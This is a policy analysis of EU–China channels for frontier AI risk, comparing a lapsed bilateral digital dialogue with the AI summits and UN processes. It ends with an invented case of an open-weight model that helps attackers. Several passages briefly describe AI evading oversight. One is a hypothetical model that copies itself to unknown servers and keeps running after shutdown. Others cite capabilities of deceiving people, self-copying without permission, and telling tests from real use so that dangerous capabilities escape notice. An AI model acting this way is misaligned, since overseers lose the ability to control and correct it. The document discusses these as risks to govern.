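# Multilateral venues or a bilateral EU–China channel on frontier AI risk

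## Do the EU and China already have a channel for frontier AI risk?

The European Union and China can discuss the dangers of the most capable AI systems in meetings that many states attend, in a channel of their own, or, as some people want, in both. These dangers cross borders because people in nearly every country can use a model released in one. Chinese laboratories release open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) that are increasingly competitive with the leading American systems and often cheaper, Gwenn Sonck wrote in *Staying engaged* (2026), a column in the state-owned newspaper China Daily. The EU is better known for regulating AI models. Its 2024 AI Act puts duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the European market, including Chinese developers.

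Since 2019 the EU has officially described China as a partner, a competitor and a systemic rival, the last because of China's different system of government. The EU would want to warn a partner about a dangerous AI model, but a competitor might profit from the technical detail in the warning, and a systemic rival might use the same technology to watch its own citizens.

Frontier AI risk is the danger of severe harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models, through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. An attacker could misuse a model to probe a power grid for weaknesses. A model that hospitals in several countries rely on could malfunction after an update and give wrong doses. Operators might lose control of a model working as an autonomous agent if it copied itself to servers they did not know about and kept running after they tried to shut it down.

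The EU and China formally have a bilateral channel that could take up frontier AI risk, the High-level Digital Dialogue, but it does not seem to have met since September 2023. A bilateral channel is a standing arrangement for official talks between the EU and China alone. A multilateral venue is a forum in which many states take part, either by invitation, as at the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023, or by right, as at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first held in July 2026.

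### The meeting of September 2023

The High-level Digital Dialogue first met in September 2020 and then lapsed for three years. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced its revival during a visit to Beijing in April 2023. Věra Jourová, a Commission vice-president, and Zhang Guoqing, a Chinese vice-premier, chaired the second meeting in Beijing that September.

Before Jourová's trip to China, a senior EU official said that the two sides needed "to discuss the extreme risks", according to the South China Morning Post's *In whirlwind China trip, EU digital boss will pitch AI global governing body* (2023). Officials said talks involving China would be useful on biohazards, cyber risks and even extinction. To illustrate possible misuse, the newspaper cited an experiment in which an AI system for developing medicines took six hours to devise 40,000 potentially lethal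 molecules. Jourová planned to promote an international panel on AI, similar to the UN's advisory body on climate change.

In Beijing, Jourová argued that the extreme risks of AI called for "effective global governance at the multilateral level", the Italian news agency ANSA reported. The EU therefore used its one bilateral meeting on the subject to argue for larger venues. Jourová also said that China's position made dialogue necessary although the two approaches were far apart, and the two sides agreed to contribute to the process that the UN secretary-general had begun, which was to produce a high-level advisory body on AI. The meeting can be read as a way of bringing China into multilateral talks, so the EU's preference for larger venues need not count against bilateral ones. Jourová also raised a UN report on the use of AI against human rights in Xinjiang, so the meeting treated China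 as both a partner and a systemic rival.

The official record contains less. The European Commission's press release reports an exchange of views on AI, in which the Commission presented its draft AI Act and stressed ethical use and human rights. It mentions neither extreme risks nor any follow-up specific to AI. The two sides did agree to resume their ICT Dialogue, technical talks on digital policy that began in 2009 and had also not been held since 2020.

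The two sides signed one document, an action plan on the safety of products sold online. Under it, the Commission and China's customs administration promise to tell each other quickly about unsafe products and to hold regular workshops on laws and best practices. The plan shows that the dialogue can produce working arrangements on products such as toys or chargers. Many people would want something similar for AI models, but neither side announced one.

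### Has it met since?

The EU and China probably don't have a channel for frontier AI risk, though at their December 2023 summit they still treated their digital dialogue as ongoing. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that both sides praised that year's high-level dialogues, including the digital one, and would continue their institutional dialogues. It also said the EU's leaders were ready to deepen cooperation on AI. In its own text, as carried by IEU Monitoring, the EU was less enthusiastic and called for a level playing field for AI that respects human rights.

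After that, the dialogue hardly appears in the documents. The EU's International Digital Strategy of June 2025 did not mention China, although Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner presenting it, said that with China "the dialogue is still ongoing", according to Agence Europe's *To boost EU's technological competitiveness, European Commission wants to focus on strategic alliances* (2025). When the EU listed the results of its work with China since December 2023, in the Council of the EU's *25th EU-China summit* (2025), it named emissions trading, the circular economy, regional policy, financial regulation and drug precursors, but no digital dialogue. A year later, the Commission's review of its digital diplomacy, in the Council of the EU's *An International Digital Strategy for the European Union* (2026), covered ministerial meetings with Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada and new dialogues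 with Kenya and Morocco, but again did not mention China. Neither side appears to have announced a third meeting of the High-level Digital Dialogue.

This evidence rests on an absence of records, and some of it is weak. Officials can hold technical talks without a press release, and a review of a strategy that left China out would naturally not mention it. The comparison with other subjects is more persuasive, because the EU does publicise its dialogues with China. The EU Delegation to China records an environment dialogue in June 2025, climate and energy dialogues in July 2025, talks on carbon markets that September, and a ministerial dialogue on water in February 2026. A third meeting on digital policy, at the level of a vice-premier, would very likely have been publicised too.

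The EU–China summit of July 2025 did not create a channel for frontier AI risk. President Xi Jinping told the EU's leaders that China was ready for "policy communication and practical cooperation" on AI, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Xi Jinping Meets with President of the European Council António Costa* (2025). The EU's account does not mention AI. Its paragraph on digital matters covers market access, Chinese data rules and malicious cyber activity originating from China. *Statement by President von der Leyen at the joint press conference* (2025), delivered after the summit, covers trade, Ukraine and climate. Xi's offer may not have been about safety, since "practical cooperation" could as easily mean joint research or business, and there is no public sign that the EU asked what he meant.

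### What the two sides built for trade

Poor relations did not prevent the EU and China from opening a new channel on trade. On 29 June 2026 China's commerce minister, Wang Wentao, and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, held the first meeting of a trade and investment mechanism in Brussels. The *Joint press statement of the China-EU Trade and Investment Consultations (TIC)* (2026), published by China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM), sets out four workstreams: the balance of trade and investment, export controls, intellectual property, and reform of the World Trade Organization. The two officials also set up joint monitoring of trade flows.

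The mechanism's working teams have held more than 20 consultations, according to MOFCOM. Xinhua's *China, EU agree to keep bilateral trade ties stable, hold next meeting* (2026) reported that the ministers met again in Beijing on 8 and 9 October, agreed on a list of outcomes, and scheduled a video conference for January 2027 and a third meeting for March.

The EU and China did this when relations were tense. Two days before the first meeting, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster wrote that China could handle even a freeze in economic ties, according to *China, EU turn to dialogue in pragmatic bid to manage deepening tensions* (Ng, 2026). China's trade surplus with the EU had reached €360.6 billion in 2025, and both sides were worried about American trade policy, so each had something large and immediate to lose. Frontier AI risk has so far caused neither of them comparable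 harm. That seems to explain the missing channel better than hostility does.

AI comes up in the trade talks as a technology whose sale may be restricted. Wang Yiwei, a Europe specialist at Renmin University, told Ng that export controls on semiconductors, AI and dual-use technologies would take successive rounds of negotiation. The joint statement calls the four workstreams "initial", so ministers could add a fifth on AI safety, but trade officials, who don't test models, would run it.

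### What fills the gap

Most recent discussion of AI dangers between Europeans and Chinese has been among people who cannot make commitments for their governments. The most developed example is a series of four unofficial, or "track two", expert dialogues in 2024 and 2025. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing ran them with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva. The participants came from think tanks, international organisations, technology companies and universities.

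CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) shows that the experts worked mainly on military AI, especially the risk that a system advising commanders might accidentally start or widen a conflict. In one scenario, such a system misidentifies a civilian ship. The experts blamed deficient training data and the difficulties of automated decisions, and noted that agencies and countries had no standard way to communicate when an incident happened. The second scenario concerned AI-enabled weapons on land and who is responsible for their unintended consequences. The experts also found that the growing role of private companies weakens direct state control over critical technologies, a problem that applies at least as much to frontier models.

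The experts recommended starting with technical faults such as bias and unreliability, and exchanging information so that countries can respond in time to incidents, including technical vulnerabilities. They also wanted the dialogue to continue regularly, with officials from defence, foreign policy and governance bodies invited as observers. The proposal to invite officials suggests that the talks had been far removed from government, at least on the European side. CISS does research for Chinese ministries, including the foreign ministry, so its findings can reach officials in Beijing. It is less clear how findings would reach Brussels from the European side. "Europe" in these meetings is also broader and less clearly defined than the EU.

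The China–Europe Cyber Dialogue, a separate meeting of experts, covers cyberspace and the UN's work on cyber security. A Chinese institute and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy organized its November 2025 session, and the Chinese foreign ministry's coordinator for cyber and digital affairs opened it (Wang, 2025, *Opening Remarks by Coordinator for Cyber and Digital Affairs*). Governments can follow such meetings closely, but the conclusions don't bind them.

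The round table of the EU and Chinese economic and social councils, which are both advisory bodies, has more official standing. The European Economic and Social Committee brings together employers, workers and civil society groups, and the China Economic and Social Council is its counterpart. Their 21st round table, in Hangzhou in September 2026, came closer to frontier AI risk than the published record of any EU–China summit. *China und EU streben nach stärker gesicherter Technologieentwicklung* (2026), a report on a Chinese state news site, says both sides called for cross-border governance of AI. Luka Bogdan, a European member, warned that if AI got out of control, the consequences would be unforeseeable and very hard to manage. Miao Wei, from China's national political advisory body, asked for more research on safety risks and for joint law enforcement against AI-related crime. Much of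 the remaining discussion was about jobs and ageing populations. The European committee can put such views to the Commission, but the Commission doesn't have to consider them.

The EU Delegation to China (2026) also held a conference in Beijing in May 2026, with more than 650 people attending in person and digital governance among the topics. The programme, in the EU Delegation to China's *2nd EU-China Conference* (2026), lists a Commission digital official and a researcher from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology on the same panel about technology up to 2030. Such panels help people get to know one another, but officials do not negotiate in front of a live stream.

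Some member states have gone further than the EU. In May 2024, during Xi's state visit to Paris, France and China issued a joint declaration on AI and global governance, in which China also said it was willing to take part in the AI summit that France was preparing for 2025. The declaration has the backing of both presidents, which gives it more authority than any expert meeting, but it is a political statement and not a treaty, and France cannot commit the Commission or the other 26 members. In July 2026 China's foreign minister toured Denmark, Sweden, Finland and Norway, and a Chinese spokesperson said that the four had agreed to strengthen dialogue on global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China, Nordic countries agree to strengthen dialogue on global AI governance* (2026). This is China's account, and Norway is outside the EU. Even so, China seems able to get AI governance onto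 the agenda of national governments while its digital dialogue with the EU is stalled.

### What the EU says it wants

The EU's official position favours both bilateral and multilateral engagement. Roberto Viola, the Commission's top digital official, spoke for the Union and its members at the Global Dialogue in Geneva. "We engage bilaterally, but also in multilateral fora", he said, according to the *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Representatives of more than 170 countries attended, according to the EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026). Viola warned that attackers could use AI to probe power grids, and said that recent developments in frontier AI had shown the importance of "timely information-sharing and cross-border preparedness". His statement did not name China or specify with whom information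 should be shared.

The EU has taken some steps on the bilateral half of that position with other countries. It and Japan have committed to an arrangement on AI research that also covers safety, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU and Japan accelerate cooperation on AI, data, quantum and chips*. The EU has no similar arrangement with China. By September 2026, the United States and China were looking for a channel of their own, according to Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026).

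The EU's heads of government held their first in-depth discussion of AI only on 13 November 2026, at an informal meeting in Dublin. They were joined by Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who has warned of its dangers, and Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, according to Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry while tackling risks* (2026). Much of the meeting was about money and competitiveness, and von der Leyen spoke of seven planned AI "gigafactories" and about €30 billion to build them. António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, also stressed supervision and international cooperation on AI governance, and said the EU would return to the issue in February 2027, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The trade ministers are due to meet for the third time a month later.

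## What have the summits and the UN achieved, and for whom do they speak?

The EU and China have no working bilateral channel, so most of what they have agreed on frontier AI risk is in texts that many other governments also signed. The AI summit series produced one clear description of the danger, in 2023, and a scientific report that experts from both sides help review. Later summits drew more signatories but led to less agreement on frontier risk. The UN, where every state has a seat, has so far produced a scientific assessment and a two-day discussion, but no commitments.

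### Four summits

| Summit | Who signed | EU | China | What they agreed on frontier AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Catastrophic harm is possible; study it together |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Two kinds of severe risk; work on thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Nothing new |
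| New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Nothing specific |

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), governments agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", by intention or by accident. They were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and models that people might fail to control. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop national safety policies, which could differ. The declaration did not oblige any government to test models or warn other governments. Even so, a European official who wants to raise loss of control with a Chinese counterpart can start from wording that both governments have accepted.

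Six months later, ministers at the AI Seoul Summit were more specific. Their *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) named two capabilities that could make a model's risks severe: giving meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work out thresholds, the points at which such risks would be severe without added safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

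Chinese officials, academics and companies joined the safety talks in Seoul, but the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not list China as a signatory. One missing signature is weak evidence that China will discuss frontier risk in general terms but hold back once a text becomes specific, since it may have objected to another part of the statement or to how the hosts drafted it. A day earlier, 16 companies, at least one of them Chinese, had signed safety commitments, under which developers were to publish how they would measure the risks of their frontier models.

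The Paris summit's closing statement did not include the thresholds. France had called the event an "action" summit, and the statement, on inclusive and sustainable AI, dealt mainly with access, work and energy. China and the EU signed it, but the United States and Britain did not. The signatories noted the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits and added none of their own on frontier risk.

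Frontier AI risk almost disappeared from the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi (2026), which contains neither the word "risk" nor the word "safety". Its passage on security recognises industry-led voluntary measures and a voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks, the Trusted AI Commons. At first 88 countries and organisations endorsed the declaration, and three more countries soon followed, according to The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The United States, China and the EU all endorsed it, probably more readily because it required nothing of them. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) uses the word "frontier" to refer to European efforts to build advanced models, including a competition, and not to a danger.

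The agenda moved away from frontier risk as the number of signatories grew. The growth alone may not explain the shift, because each host also chose a theme.

India organized its summit around seven pillars, including skills, access to computing and economic growth. A smaller summit with the same host might well have produced a similar text.

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". One of the summit's two priorities includes the safe use of AI, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Swissinfo reported that the United Arab Emirates will host the next summit in 2028.

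### A report and a network

The *International AI Safety Report*, which the governments at Bletchley Park requested, is one of two products of the early summits that have lasted. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the writing of the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China and the EU but not the United States, nominated experts to review the drafts. These experts give only technical feedback, and the writers decide what goes in. Two scientists from Tsinghua University are also among the senior advisers. The report makes no specific policy recommendations.

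The second edition concentrates on frontier risks. Bengio and colleagues found that models more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year, but most efforts to manage risk remained voluntary. European and Chinese officials can use these findings as a common starting point, but a yearly synthesis of existing research can't cover the capabilities of a model released last week.

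The second product is a network of AI safety institutes, state-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. It grew out of the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), in which ten countries and the EU, but not China, supported closer cooperation on the science of AI safety. The network began that November. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety", and made Britain the coordinator, according to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is still not a member, although it has set up its own safety body.

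The network completed its first guidance on best practice in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the advice on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out everything a model can do. Without such guidance, two institutes can test the same model and reach different conclusions. Canada's institute argued at the same time that evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold sensitive details about weapons and cyberattacks. China can read the published guidance but has no part in writing it.

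### The UN's panel and its dialogue

The UN began later and on a larger scale. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, creating the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Both deal only with civilian AI, so their remit excludes the military accidents that the Tsinghua expert dialogues examined.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out how the Panel is chosen. After an open call, the secretary-general recommends 40 people, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to a press release from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and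 inclusive AI* (2026). The membership list from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) includes researchers from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Uganda as well as France, Austria and Finland. The co-chairs are Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Because Bengio also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, agreement between the two bodies is weaker confirmation than it would be if different people led them.

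The Panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and will publish its first comprehensive one in 2027. It warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities (United Nations, 2026) and concluded that nobody can currently guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm (eWeek, *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*). It also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Frontier risk was one of many subjects the Panel covered, along with jobs, human rights, the environment and the mental health of people who use chatbots. Its next short papers will include one on child safety and one on the environment.

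Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend policies, arguing that this would politicise the Panel's work on evidence. The resolution gave them little choice, since it asks for a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report. Their restraint probably makes it easier for governments as different as China's and France's to accept the findings. It also leaves governments to decide how to respond, and the UN has provided the Global Dialogue for that discussion.

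The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and counts of who came differ a great deal:

- CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants.
- The EEAS counted more than 4,200 participants, from over 170 countries.
- The Dialogue's co-chairs spoke of 2,200 people from over 100 countries, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

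These figures probably count different things. Some participants came from companies and charities, and two other UN events took place in Geneva that week. The 163 delegations are the best guide to how many governments took part. All 193 UN members could attend, so roughly 30 seem to have sent nobody.

The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a non-binding summary instead of negotiating a declaration. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points on which they saw convergence: AI holds promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks; gaps in computing power and skills persist; human rights, and children in particular, need protection; and no government or company can govern AI alone. Safe and trustworthy AI was one of the meeting's four themes, but none of these points is specifically about severe harm from frontier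 models.

Costa Rica made a more practical proposal, for a minimum level of compatibility between national rules by 2027. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), this could include shared terms, comparable categories of risk and compatible systems for reporting incidents. If the EU and China both adopted compatible reporting systems, each could understand the other's incident reports, though they would still need to agree to share them.

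The Dialogue's second session is due in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must consult governments and seek "common understandings on priority areas", which could give frontier risk a firmer place on the agenda or leave it out. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues pointed out that the Dialogue has no mandate beyond that session. The General Assembly may extend the mandate when it reviews its wider digital agreement.

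### Does a seat for everyone make the UN the right place?

Advocates of the UN route say that the countries most exposed to AI's consequences have had the least say in its rules. The ITU makes this case for the Dialogue, where every government has an equal seat. About 165 UN members were not at Bletchley Park. Many of them have no company that builds frontier models, but their hospitals could depend on a model that fails, and criminals could use one against their banks. It seems unfair for the countries that create these risks to decide alone how much risk everyone else must bear.

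An equal seat doesn't give a country equal influence. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". A senior ITU official told the same gathering that binding global rules were essentially unachievable in the current political climate. The Panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Chatham House concludes that the UN process cannot impose binding constraints on either country. The EU signs summit declarations in its own name, but it is an observer in the General Assembly, where its 27 member states have the votes.

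Critics have also questioned whether the Panel is independent. Secretary-General António Guterres called it "fully independent" in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) replied in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel had not resolved how it understands, secures and demonstrates that independence. Governments had already argued about this when they created the Panel. According to CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the Panel and a larger part in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. This disagreement complicates the legitimacy argument, because giving governments more control would make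 the Panel more representative of states but its findings easier to dismiss as politics.

A harder problem for UN leadership on frontier risk is that governments put capacity-building first, meaning help with things like computing power, data and skills. They were the only group to do so in the consultation before Geneva, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, while most other groups put safety first. Governments decide at the UN, so the more faithfully the Dialogue reflects what they want, the more of its two days a year will go to capacity-building and the less to frontier risk. An organiser could put frontier risk at the top anyway, but would then be overruling the governments whose participation makes the Dialogue legitimate.

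This conflict is real but partial. A ranking doesn't show that governments consider safety unimportant, and some capacity-building is also safety work, because a country with nobody able to test a model can do little about its dangers.

Supporters of the UN can also reply that people won't follow rules that lack wide consent. If a few rich countries agree to restrict a dangerous open-weight model, anyone who has downloaded it can still run it in a country that took no part in the agreement. That country's government has little reason to spend money on enforcement, and may cooperate only if it gets help with computing and skills. This argument is persuasive for rules about how people use models, but less so for rules about building them, because a handful of governments have jurisdiction over most of the necessary computing power. A warning about a dangerous model needs even less consent,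 since one government can give it and another can act on it.

### China's own multilateral organisation

A venue with many members isn't necessarily neutral. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it at a conference in Shanghai, where its headquarters are also planned. Chinese officials present it as a place for countries to cooperate on innovation, but Tanner and colleagues see it as part of an attempt to build an alternative structure for governing AI.

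Western governments have probably stayed outside WAICO. About three weeks before the signing in Shanghai, the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip and AI supply chains. If China proposed discussing frontier risk at WAICO, it could fairly call the organisation multilateral, but the EU would be entering a body that China had designed and would host. China could object on similar grounds to the network of safety institutes, which Britain coordinates and which has no Chinese member.

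The UN is closer to neutral, but countries compete for influence there too. Stokel-Walker observes that whoever writes the benchmarks decides what counts as safe, and during the Geneva week a Chinese state-backed academy launched an international initiative on testing AI models. The initiative builds on a 2025 ITU standard.

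## What could a bilateral channel do that the larger venues cannot?

A bilateral channel could carry a confidential warning within hours to officials who can give orders to an AI company. Neither the AI summit series nor the UN has staff assigned to do this. The benefit is smaller than some advocates of a channel expect, and it depends on whether Brussels and Beijing would believe each other's warnings.

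### Who is proposing one

The most detailed proposal is Chinese. In *AI provides potential problem-solving synergy* (2025), Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University, called for a high-level EU–China dialogue on AI governance, with regular meetings and a joint task force. Lu also proposed a jointly supported centre that would test large models for security weaknesses and give early warning of misuse.

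The article appeared in the state-owned China Daily and is only partly about safety. Lu also recommends Chinese models such as DeepSeek's as an opportunity for Europe, proposes joint research platforms for companies, and asks the EU to help China oppose American-led groupings on technology rules. A European government might want the early warnings without the other proposals.

Tom Abram, a research fellow at the French Foundation for Strategic Research, makes a narrower case in *Why we should cooperate with China on AI regulation* (2026), an interview with the Stockholm institute ISDP. Abram thinks Europe and China should cooperate on AI governance despite their trade disputes, as they do on climate change, because AI-enabled cyberattacks and other misuse cross borders. Abram wants this cooperation to be "targeted and pragmatic", focused on safety and alert to vulnerabilities. Abram also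 thinks Europe could learn from China's early rules on labelling AI-generated content and its registers of algorithms. Abram supports deeper dialogue but doesn't design a body to hold it, and would also use existing forums such as UNESCO.

### Why two parties might manage it

In a bilateral channel, the EU and China could pick a narrow subject, such as models that help with cyberattacks, and spend a whole meeting on it without taking time from anyone else's priorities. In the larger venues, governments at the UN put capacity-building first, and each summit host chooses a theme.

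A bilateral channel can also keep the details of a warning confidential. A precise warning about what a model can do for attackers is useful to them too, and it would probably leak if it were sent to 193 governments. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have a confidentiality arrangement with it. Such an arrangement could be multilateral, but the EU and China would probably find it easier to agree on one between themselves.

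A bilateral channel could let regulators talk to each other without going through ministers. If a Chinese official doubts a European test result, the useful questions are technical ones that diplomats would have to pass on to someone else, such as which version of the model the testers used and whether they had removed its safeguards.

The last argument for a bilateral channel is speed, though it is easy to overstate. A standing contact can take a call the same day, whereas the summits and the Global Dialogue meet only about once a year. A multilateral network for AI incidents could also be fast, since national cyber-emergency teams in many countries already warn one another about software flaws. But nobody has built an AI incident network that includes China, and two parties could probably set up a contact line sooner.

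### Who would sit at the table

The EU would send its AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under the AI Act, the Office can demand documents from a developer, test a model, and require the developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Openly licensed models are exempt from some of the Act's duties unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. These enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026, so the Office has had little time to use them. It could offer China test findings and experience of running a broad AI law.

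China's closest equivalent is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which is also the country's internet censor. Abram describes it as the central regulator, which has issued the most consequential rules and keeps the registers of algorithms and models. It could share information from those registers and, more importantly, put pressure on Chinese developers.

The China AI Safety and Development Association looks like a more comfortable partner. Leading Chinese institutions launched it at the Paris summit and presented it as China's counterpart to foreign safety institutes, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The association could offer researchers and testing methods, but it is not a regulator and can't order a company to do anything. In both China and the United States, authority and the ability to test models are often held by different people,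 according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*.

Two more Chinese bodies would be useful: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, and CNCERT, the national cyber-emergency team. CAICT expanded its safety benchmark in February 2026 to cover deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Staff from both bodies are vice-chairs of a new working group on AI safety standards. Its chair, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab, has raised the idea of countries recognising each other's test results.

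The Chinese foreign ministry might still insist on leading the talks. Its Coordinator for AI Affairs is Sun Xiaobo (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs Attends Press*, 2026). European regulators could then have a diplomat as their main counterpart, with CAC officials in a secondary role.

### What they could safely share

Cooperation on AI safety can be dangerous. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) identifies four risks. Joint research might make AI more capable everywhere, or help one rival catch up with the other. It might expose secrets, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure. A partner might also plant a hidden flaw in shared software. The paper then compares four areas of work.

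| Area | Examples | What could go wrong | How hard to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident; rules on who reports what to whom | One side shapes the standards to suit itself | Easier |
| Verification | Checking claims about computing use, or whether AI made an image | Inspectors learn about chips or data-centre security | Easier |
| Infrastructure | Shared computing power and testing software | A partner misuses the computers or plants a flaw | Harder |
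| Evaluations | Testing what a model can do | Testing methods reveal how to get more out of a model | Harder |

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

Bucknall and colleagues used the United States and China as their case study, and the risks would differ somewhat for Europe. The EU has fewer frontier capabilities that China could learn from, so it has less to fear from helping a rival catch up, but its power grids and water systems are no less vulnerable to attack.

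The ranking complicates the case for a bilateral channel. The EU and China could safely agree on what counts as an AI incident, but fifty countries could do the same, and Costa Rica has already proposed something similar at the UN. Confidentiality between two regulators matters most for findings about weapons and cyberattacks, but Bucknall and colleagues single out testing for cyberattack capability as a case that may expose sensitive information.

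One way around this is to share a test's result and keep the method secret. The AI Office could tell the CAC which model is dangerous and how severe the problem is without revealing the prompts. The two sides could agree in advance on what such a notice contains. That agreement would be a protocol, and protocols are among the easier things to share.

### An invented case: a model that helps hackers

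The following case is invented. One Monday in December, testers working for the AI Office find that an open-weight model can guide someone with little training through breaking into control software that water companies use in Europe, China and elsewhere. A Chinese company released the model the week before, and people have already downloaded it 200,000 times.

Nobody can recall those copies, but it is still worth repairing the control software, warning the water companies, and stopping the developer's planned January release of a stronger version. The EU can do much of this alone. Its cybersecurity agencies can alert European water companies and the software's maker, and the AI Office can act against the developer on the European market. The EU needs China's help to stop the January release everywhere and to warn Chinese water companies.

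If the EU relies on the summits, it has nobody in Beijing to call. The AI Office can tell the network of safety institutes the same day, and Britain's institute might confirm the result by the end of the week, but China does not belong to the network. The next summit is six months away, long after the January release. Ministers could mention the case in a declaration there, but the declaration would not bind the developer.

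At the UN, the EU could approach the Scientific Panel, whose two Chinese members serve in a personal capacity and can't instruct a company. The Panel might publish a short paper some weeks or months later, without recommending any action, and governments could discuss it at the Global Dialogue in May. The UN would be most useful for reaching countries that can't test models themselves. For example, a water company in Peru might hear of the danger through the UN but wouldn't hear of it through an EU–China channel.

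With a bilateral line, an official at the AI Office calls a named contact at the CAC on Monday and sends a one-page notice with the model's name, the severity of the problem and the kind of software at risk. On Tuesday, CAICT starts trying to reproduce the result and CNCERT warns Chinese water companies. By Friday, the CAC has told the developer to postpone the January version. Each regulator acts under its existing legal powers, and everything after the first call depends on the CAC deciding to act.

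This scenario is optimistic. The CAC might suspect that the EU wants to keep a cheap competitor out of its market, or might need weeks to agree on a response with other agencies. When OpenClaw, an AI agent program, spread quickly through China in early 2026, a vulnerability database run by the industry ministry issued a warning on 5 February, and CNCERT issued its own in mid-March. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, argue in a paper described by Concordia AI that China lacks adequate ways to assess open-source models or track their spread. If they are right, the CAC might not know where the copies had gone, even if it wanted to help.

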